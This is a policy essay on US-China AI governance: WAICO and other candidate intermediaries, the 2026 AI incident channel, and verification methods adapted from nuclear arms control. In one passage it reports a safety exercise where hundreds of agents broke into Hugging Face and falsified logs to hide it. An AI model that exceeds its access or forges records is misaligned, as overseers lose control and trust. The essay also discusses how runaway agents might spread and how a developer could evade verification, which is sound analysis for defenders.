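Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning technical standards and promoting open-source software. Its stated purposes also include addressing AI's risks jointly. None of the functions he lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or receive a secret test result.

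A Council of all member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. China has no veto. The Council needs two thirds of its members present and first tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. With 29 members, the minimum would be 14 votes, one more than Magliveras calculates.

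The quorum and voting rules matter more at the beginning, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members could then hold a meeting, and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. Magliveras worries that WAICO might become little more than a bilateral arrangement until others ratify.

Member states will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Union, the UN's agency for international mail, puts countries into ten classes, with a lower one for the poorest. WAICO may also earn income from joint projects. It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore donate to a body that helps set standards for its products.

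### WAICO's members and its uncertain start

Eight more countries had joined by August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards policy, lists 16 WAICO members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus belong, but so do Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia. Neither the United States nor any European Union member has joined. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, so joining one does not yet rule out joining the other.

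IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026) reported that by 3 November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China's planning agency was still working to turn it into a functioning organisation. Six days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China had been the first to ratify the agreement. He described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

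Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. It is unclear whether a third country has also accepted it. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. In early December 2026, WAICO had a headquarters city and many signatories, but it may not have legally existed.

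### Western suspicion of WAICO

Western critics doubt WAICO's motives and substance. Some participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO an exercise in optics with no clear commitments. They also complained that few African countries took part, which seems inconsistent with the 13 on SESEC's list. SESEC asks whether members with little AI expertise will shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's.

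Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, make the most specific case against Chinese rules, arguing that Chinese AI safety policy has so far focused above all on regime security. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, includes a category for "sensitive politics", covering territorial sovereignty and historical questions. If a Chinese-hosted body used such a benchmark, an American model could receive a poor safety score for its answer about Taiwan.

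CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives has much the same problem, in reverse. Each government's testers treat political answers as a safety or security issue, and a model could fail one country's test by giving the answer the other wants. Tests of whether a model can break into a computer have much less of this problem, because the computer's owner can see whether the attack worked.

American officials would also worry about Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. WAICO might obtain immunity for its offices and files, as international organisations usually do, but it would still employ Chinese citizens, and local companies would probably supply its network. There is no evidence that China has misused WAICO, but WAICO has so far held little information worth stealing.

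WAICO's defenders reply that it is open to every state and fills a gap. Magliveras thinks the UN should have taken on the task and blames its endless discussions for leaving room for others. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023. Even Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in international AI bodies and help shape the rules, so that China does not write them alone.

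### The three hosts side by side

The table separates what the public record documents from what can only be inferred about a future intermediary.

| | US-led body built on CAISI | UN body | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Documented: Congress funds CAISI. Inferred: Washington would pay most of the cost of a larger body. | Documented: all members fund the regular UN budget, the United States 22% and China about 20%. Inferred: an inspectorate would use a similar scale. | Documented: members pay on a postal-union scale, and donors may add money with the Council's approval. Inferred: China would be the largest source. |
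| Who appoints | Documented: the Commerce Department chooses CAISI's leaders. Inferred: partner countries would get some posts. | Documented: the Secretary-General nominates the panel and the General Assembly appoints it. Inferred: the Secretary-General would hire inspectors. | Documented: the Council elects its chair, and WAICO was still settling its leadership in August 2026. Inferred: China would have a strong say over the Secretariat. |
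| Whose law applies | Documented: US law governs CAISI. | Documented: the Charter and a 1946 convention protect UN staff and files from national courts and searches. | Documented: WAICO's own agreement, with Chinese law binding Chinese citizens. Inferred: a deal with China would give it some immunity. |
| Who could see raw data | Documented: CAISI's staff see the results of their own tests. Inferred: US security agencies could ask for them. | Documented: the panel works from existing research. Inferred: an inspectorate's staff could come from any of 193 countries. | Documented: none of its listed functions involves secret test data. Inferred: the Secretariat, and perhaps Chinese agencies, could see any that it received. |

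The UN has the best legal protection of the three and is the only one to which the United States and China pay nearly equal shares. But its support is the least balanced, since the United States voted against its panel. CAISI has the staff and the experience, but China could not stop the data CAISI holds from reaching the rest of the US government. WAICO lacks both experience and data, and the United States is not a member.

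Changing the host might not change China's answer. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept any agreement that gives a third party access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its own industry by treaty. Its judgement about China is an outside assessment, not a Chinese statement. If it is correct, an intermediary in Washington, Geneva or Shanghai would have to work without access to the weights, using whatever else each country could show. The US and Chinese governments used none of the three hosts when they agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents.

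## 2026: The direct US–China channel with no intermediary

### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments returned to direct talks about AI risks in 2026, after a scare over an American model. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to repair their systems, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point for restarting talks.

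Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Afterwards Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) noted a month later that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement.

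An earlier dialogue between officials from both countries, held in Geneva in May 2024, made no progress. MacCarthy and Schonander think the delegations were mismatched. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. Asia Society instead describes the American team as generalists from the State Department and the White House. The two accounts contradict each other about the Americans, but both imply that a useful dialogue needs people who understand the models and have the authority to follow up.

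In September 2026 the dialogue became part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, had set up the dialogue and held its first session between 20 and 23 September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced they would also create a channel for AI incidents.

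### Two accounts of what the leaders agreed

Each government wrote only a few sentences about AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the clearest American account came from a television interview with Bessent, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents alongside Xinhua's report.

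| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one | The two countries agree to establish one |
| "Super intelligence" as the name for AI | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
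| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control |

The September texts describe the channel almost identically, and in both the governments only promise to create it. The disagreement about the name matters little, though it shows how differently the two governments can report one conversation. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this.

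The difference over military AI matters more. Bessent described a joint commitment, but the Chinese wording is a general appeal by Xi that doesn't mention military decisions. With no third party to keep a common record, outsiders have to choose between the two versions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the commitment would work or how anyone would monitor it.

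Such a statement may still be worth having. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each country thought this restraint a good idea regardless of what the other did. That also limits the precedent, because a government that wants to slow down only if its rival does needs to know whether the rival has.

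### Nobody has said what the channel is for

The channel was not working when the leaders met in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that it was not yet operational and that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither government appears to have opened the channel by early December.

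The channel also has no stated terms. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end. Neither government has published a response time.

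Specialists who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents would warrant a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

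During a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If American agents did the same to a Chinese platform, Triolo's test would require a notice, while Chan's might not unless the agents caused serious damage. But a government that finds hundreds of foreign agents hiding their activity on its networks may suspect an attack well before they cause any damage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

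According to VOA, Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The channel can coexist with this policy because a government can report an escaped agent without revealing how to build one, but regular reports on unreleased models would probably conflict with it.

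Some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared falling behind (Asia Times, 2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington has rejected that role for the UN, so the direct channel may be the only arrangement that both governments currently accept.

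### A design for the channel

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a more detailed plan in July, two months before the governments' announcement. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, defines an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not count.

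The proposed channel would be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in AI and each additional country would bring its own agenda. It would carry only technical facts about incidents. Using it would be voluntary and would commit neither side to anything else. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal, and their staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working. Its scope could widen later, and other countries might join.

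Civilian agencies would run the channel. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department for the American side, with technical help from CAISI. The department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which is led by a diplomat with a military officer as deputy. An AI version could be led by a diplomat with a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that oversees security assessments of AI models before release. The regulator is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and the plan would involve it only in its state role. The regulator could also lead without the foreign ministry, which would put American callers in touch with technical staff sooner.

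The governments have so far put other people in charge. Bessent has the President's confidence, but Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI and that his small staff will be stretched. CAISI has the expertise, but its position is unsettled. In April the White House forced out its new head, who had previously worked at Anthropic, after four days. Placing the dialogue under the trade talks also makes it depend on how those talks go, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Karson and Koh worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally threatened by AI accidents.

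### Why the design leaves out blame and intelligence

Under the plan, the channel would cover dangers that both governments share, such as an AI agent escaping human control or criminals stealing a model. Officials would not use it to make accusations or exchange intelligence, and they would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state.

This restriction makes sense because an accusation invites a denial, and officials who expect accusations may stop answering. Evidence for an accusation also often reveals how a government obtained it, the same problem that made states reluctant to give intelligence to the IAEA. A technical notice can leave out both the accusation and the evidence. It might cover when an agent escaped, which kinds of system it attacks and how to block it.

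But the receiving government will immediately want to know whether the other government was behind the incident. A notice that an American company has lost control of an agent partly answers this, because it identifies the source and implies an accident. The exclusion therefore works better for accusations than for admissions.

An admission is also hard to interpret, since a government that had attacked on purpose might call it an accident too. A warning is fairly convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because it would spoil a deliberate attack, but much less so if it arrives after the victim has complained.

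### Earlier lines went unanswered

The United States and China already have hotlines, and their record is poor. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, which China left unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

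A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. Suppose that runaway agents controlled ten computers and doubled that number every four hours. After 48 hours they would control about 41,000. A channel for AI incidents would need staff on duty at both ends and an agreed form for notices, so that nobody had to arrange a meeting first.

Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Their view is supported by the break in talks on avoiding accidents at sea, which stopped after Pelosi's 2022 visit and resumed only in April 2024, about twenty months later, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. But the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 was meant for the countries' political leaders, so civilian control alone was not enough to keep it working. Regular use does not guarantee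 that a channel will survive either, since the maritime talks rest on a 1998 agreement and still broke off.

Military contacts have recovered since. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries' crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that maritime talks followed in Shanghai later that month. But these meetings took place while relations were friendly. Earlier lines failed when one country believed the other had harmed or insulted it, and an American AI agent out of control in a Chinese power grid would create the same situation.

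A written notice would be somewhat more robust than a telephone call, because Chinese technicians could act on an American description of a dangerous agent even if their leaders refused to reply. Washington would not know whether anyone had read the notice, but it could still limit the damage.

### Companies have to report first

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of, and private companies run most of the AI systems involved. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without domestic reporting rules, an American company could spend a week investigating an escaped agent while officials in Washington, unaware of it, told Beijing they knew of no incidents.

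Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would not wait for it to improve before negotiating a channel. Negotiation also takes time, and they think AI risks are growing too fast to do one after the other. China has at least begun to plan for AI emergencies by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its 2025 national emergency plan.

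Starting early seems sensible as long as neither side reads too much into silence. Until companies have to report incidents, a quiet month may mean that nothing happened, that a company didn't disclose an incident, or that a government decided not to pass it on.

### Data-centre lists and reports on unreleased models

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He recommends, among other measures, that the two governments share much more with each other by exchanging the locations of major AI data centres and updates on what developers' unreleased systems can do. He expects this to help prepare for later verification and to show each government whether its rival is close to a catastrophically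 dangerous system.

The updates would have to arrive early, because a government can act against a dangerous model most easily before its training is finished. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. Once the model exists, its developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

The two halves of the exchange differ in how easily a rival could check them. Satellite images, power supplies and chip sales records would show whether a list of large data centres was roughly complete, although Barnett expects some states to withhold military sites. Like any count of chips, the list would become less useful as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, a model that takes 30,000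 chips to train today would need only 500 next year, few enough to fit in an unlisted building.

A government cannot use satellites to check a rival's report on an unreleased model. The rival might understate what its best system can do so that the other side relaxes, or overstate it to discourage an attack. Knowing this, the recipient will discount the report. Incident notices are more credible, because the recipient can search its own networks for the agent described and because admitting to an accident is embarrassing.

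MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should avoid bargains of this kind for now. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". MacCarthy and Schonander instead want experts to meet often and exchange methods for testing models and limiting misuse, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. Methods are easier to exchange honestly than results, because Chinese engineers can try an American test on their own models and see whether it works.

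A direct channel suits warnings, test methods and statements of policy, and it avoids the need for an intermediary in Washington, Geneva or Shanghai that one of the governments would distrust. It could also carry a list of data centres or a claim about an unreleased model. But if the United States used it to tell China that no American company had trained a system above an agreed limit, the channel would give China no way to check.

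## 1996–2026: Checking a rival's claims without seeing its secrets

If Washington told Beijing that no American company had trained a system above an agreed limit, Chinese inspectors could check the claim by reading every company's code, training data and model weights, but no American government would allow that. Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia wanted to show that they had taken plutonium out of their weapons programmes without revealing how the weapons worked.

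### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a joint study proposed by Russia. The two countries had declared some of their weapons plutonium surplus, and the IAEA was to confirm that it never went back into bombs. Some of this plutonium was in forms that were secret, such as warhead components. Mayhew (2021) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that ordinary measurements could have revealed weapon designs to the inspectors. The NPT forbids the nuclear powers from helping other states get the bomb, even indirectly, so keeping the designs from IAEA staff was a legal duty as well as a national interest.

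The experts therefore reduced the inspection to three yes-or-no questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The host would put the container inside a closed box. Instruments in the box would use gamma rays to check the first two and a neutron count to check the third, comparing the measurements with the agreed values. Inspectors would see only a green light for yes or a red light for no. If anyone opened the box, it would shut down. Such a device, called an information barrier, shows an inspector the answer to an agreed question but hides the measurement.

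Both sides have to trust the box. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish certification, by which the host makes sure that the equipment reveals nothing secret, from authentication, by which the inspector makes sure that it measures accurately. Each check tends to undermine the other. If the IAEA supplied the box, American and Russian experts would examine it with methods they would not disclose, and they might never give it back. If they did, the IAEA would have to find out whether they had altered it. A box built by the host would be no better, since a dishonest host could wire the green light to stay on.

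The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but they ran out of time. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years. In 2002, the American and Russian leaders declared the study complete and promised further three-way talks, which never took place. The technical method covered only plutonium, and the parties still disagreed about when material could leave IAEA monitoring. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since one unofficial estimate put the whole scheme at $10 million a year.

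American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009. Russian security officials were satisfied with it, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. Mayhew sees a problem here that could easily arise with AI too: governments put little effort into verification tools until they want an agreement, and by the time the tools are ready they may no longer want one.

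### A warhead test that records no secrets

Yes-or-no questions also let a host that knows the agreed minimum work out how much material it can remove undetected. If the minimum were 2 kg and a container held 4 kg, the host could remove 1.9 kg and still get a green light. Comparing the whole object with a real warhead would catch this, but that would normally require a detailed and very secret picture of both.

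In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to make the comparison without taking the picture. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he never saw how many marbles those buckets started with.

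For a warhead, the marbles are neutrons. A beam passes through the object and hits a set of detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. When a neutron strikes a droplet, it may turn into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics, so there is no circuit for the host to rig or the inspector to bug. Before the test, the host secretly exposes each tube to just enough neutrons that

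preload + expected count from a real warhead = agreed total.

The agreed total in the 2014 simulation was 5,000 bubbles per tube. Suppose a real warhead would add 3,200 bubbles to a particular tube. The host preloads that tube with 1,800, so after the test it shows 5,000, with a chance variation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000). A tube behind a thicker part of the warhead has a larger preload and also ends at about 5,000. The inspector sees about the same number in every tube and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake added 3,500 bubbles instead, the tube would show 5,300, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

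A dishonest host could get round this by preloading 1,500 for the fake. The inspector therefore tests the suspect item alongside a reference warhead, such as one from a missile on active duty. The host supplies two preloaded tubes, and the inspector randomly assigns one to each object. If the 1,500 tube goes with the fake, both tubes end at 5,000 and the fraud succeeds. If the inspector assigns them the other way round, the reference shows 4,700 and the fake 5,300. The host must fix the preloads before it knows the assignment, so it has a 50% chance of exposure each time. After five rounds, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives a rounded figure of 95%.

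The method has done well in simulations and in one simple experiment. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated replacing the tungsten in a test object with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the substitution less than 1% of the time, but it flagged 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would have to test again. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built the equipment and tried it on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. A pattern identical to the reference produced only random noise, while three altered patterns stood out clearly. A fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance alone would produce about once in 77 tries, so Philippe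 and colleagues recommend repeating the test or tightening the standard for changes that small.

The tests used no nuclear material, and testing a real weapon would be harder. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the original test cannot by itself distinguish weapon material from a well-chosen substitute. Later versions use neutrons of several energies to make such substitutes easier to detect.

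*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, raises two more basic objections. First, the test shows only that objects are alike. If the inspector has no independent reason to trust the reference warhead, every object could pass even if all of them were empty containers. Second, a test that goes wrong can reveal secrets. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, for instance, the inspector would see the bare preloads, which amount to a negative of the warhead's image. Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the inspector photograph the tubes without developing the film. The host would then check the tubes for stray information before releasing them, and the inspector could use the photographs to check that nobody had altered them in the meantime.

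### Four things to check about an AI developer

AI inspectors could reuse the rule that the host must commit itself before the inspector chooses. They could also compare two copies of a model easily, because a computer can reduce a file of model weights to a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. But a match would show only that a company had tested the same model it was using. A rival also wants to know how the company made the model, what it can do, and whether a better one exists elsewhere.

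*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that the developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will target the weakest check, so making the other three strong does not compensate for a weak one.

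The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence. All six are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and most would miss a small project. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues thought the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until research had advanced a good deal.

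In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that most other verification methods needed years of research. They remained hopeful because inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. But more access also exposes more secrets, so this is less reassuring for the United States and China.

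### Records from chips and cables

A chip could keep a record of its own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. That software could issue a signed certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. A developer might delete a certificate to hide a job, so the chip would also keep a running count of the certificates issued, which could only go up, and inspectors would compare that count with the number of certificates they received. They would not need to see the code or data, because software approved by both sides could examine them in a protected area of the chip and release only the result.

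A limited open-source version of such certificates already exists, but the chip is the weak point. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of protection, and lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies. Software updates often can't fix a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

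A network tap is a separate device that copies a sample of the data passing between servers. It can't store everything, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. The sample could include parts of the model weights, so the tap would send it to a sealed computer, which would compare it with the declared work and report to the inspectors only whether the two matched. In mid-2025 nobody knew how to prove from such traffic that a cluster had run only the declared program. Encrypting the traffic protects the weights from thieves but makes the tap useless unless the sealed computer has the key.

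A related design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Even if work had begun at once and gone to plan, the design would not have been ready for mass production until late 2026. One fund gave $4.1 million for research on such devices in 2024, and another announced between $2 million and $10 million in 2025 for chip-based methods more generally, both small sums for equipment that has to withstand a great power's intelligence services.

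A cruder method reveals almost nothing. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but restrict what goes in and out of the group. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic, since text is compact, but training a large model across many groups means constantly exchanging updates to its weights. A limit of one megabyte a second would allow roughly 250,000 words or pieces of words through each second, but an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take 23 days to send, and training requires many thousands of updates. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and watch the building, but they would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. But developers are getting better at training models over slow connections, so a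 limit that works today may be too loose next year.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Inspectors can use these to check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer loads its code, data and checkpoints onto a sealed computer, and the inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints. The computer starts from the first, repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the second. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. The match will not be exact, because large groups of chips produce slightly different results each time, but in some experiments these differences were small compared with the traces of cheating.

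The inspectors can leave most of the run unchecked, for the same reason that they can count a sample of chips. If the developer has falsified 1% of the segments, 300 random checks find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This holds only if the developer hands over the complete record before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, just as the warhead's owner had to fix the preloads first. The choice must also be random, and recomputing a false segment must always expose it. If recomputing exposes a false segment only half the time, the probability of detection falls to 78%. The share of segments that are false affects this probability even more. If a run has 10,000 segments and only one is false, 300 checks will find it just 3% of the time.

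A developer may need to falsify only one segment of a training record to cheat. It could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one, leaving a mismatch only at the join. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that need little computation, so that inspectors can apply them to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

The computing needed for the checks depends on how many segments the developer divides the run into. In the earlier example, the run occupies 32,000 chips for 90 days. If it has 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the work, which would take a sealed cluster of 1,000 chips 86 days. With 100,000 segments, the same number of checks would take about nine days, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, or 100 petabytes at a terabyte each.

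A successful recomputation also does not prove that the training happened as declared. A developer could invent a history that leads to the right weights, or write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden among the data. One defence is to make the developer start from random weights and take its data in a random order it cannot choose. Another is to check each checkpoint for signs of the data used just before it, which should be present because models retain their most recent training data best.

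Random ordering doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress that perplexity scores don't reflect. Only a few experiments have tested any of these defences.

Recomputation also covers only the jobs that the developer declares. To find other jobs on the same chips, inspectors would compare the total declared work with an estimate of what the chips could have done, based partly on their electricity use. Nuclear material accounting works in a similar way and has the same problem with measurement error. AI chips can run at under 1% to around 90% of their top speed depending on the task, so power use is a rough guide. If the estimate for a site with 32,000 chips were uncertain by 10%, about 3,200 chips could be doing undeclared work. After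 two years of improvements in training methods, that might be almost enough to repeat the whole 90-day run.

### Testing a model in a sealed room

Inspectors have to run a model to find out what it can do. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspectors want to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare the model to pass. A jointly guarded cluster could protect both. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control the room around them, blocking radio signals, watching the operators, searching people on their way out and limiting how much information left the building. The inspectors would leave with the agreed result, and the weights and questions would stay inside. Who should own and staff the building is a question of institutional design.

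Limiting outgoing information strongly protects the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 8 trillion bits, while pass-or-fail results from 300 tests take up only 300, far too few to rebuild the model. But 300 bits are enough to reveal how many parameters the model has, or some trick in its design, if inspectors can slip suitable questions into the tests. The developer would therefore want software to restrict what inspectors can test, and might let them run the model but never examine individual weights.

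Fixed tests leak the least, but their designers have to foresee everything that might go wrong. Human experts can follow up a strange result, but they also remember what they see. AI systems might eventually do the follow-up, since operators could erase the systems' memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were not sure in 2025 when AI would be reliable enough for this, but AI agents have improved quickly since.

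Some of this already works on a smaller scale. Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area where only approved programs can run. Nvidia offers a version, and Huawei has described one. Britain's AI Security Institute used the feature to run safety evaluations confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot is the closest trial so far of what an intermediary would do. But the institute and Anthropic were already working together, so the pilot did not test whether the method would withstand attacks by a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand them. A separate, physically guarded cluster would depend less on the security of the chips, but by December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to build one.

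### Hidden sites and hidden abilities

None of these devices can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites find most big sites, but a government could put one underground or spread the work over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting at the few factories that make them. New chips could also help prove where they are by answering signals from computers at known locations. A chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km from the computer, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough position. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to make another device answer instead. Millions of chips already in use were also not built for such checks.

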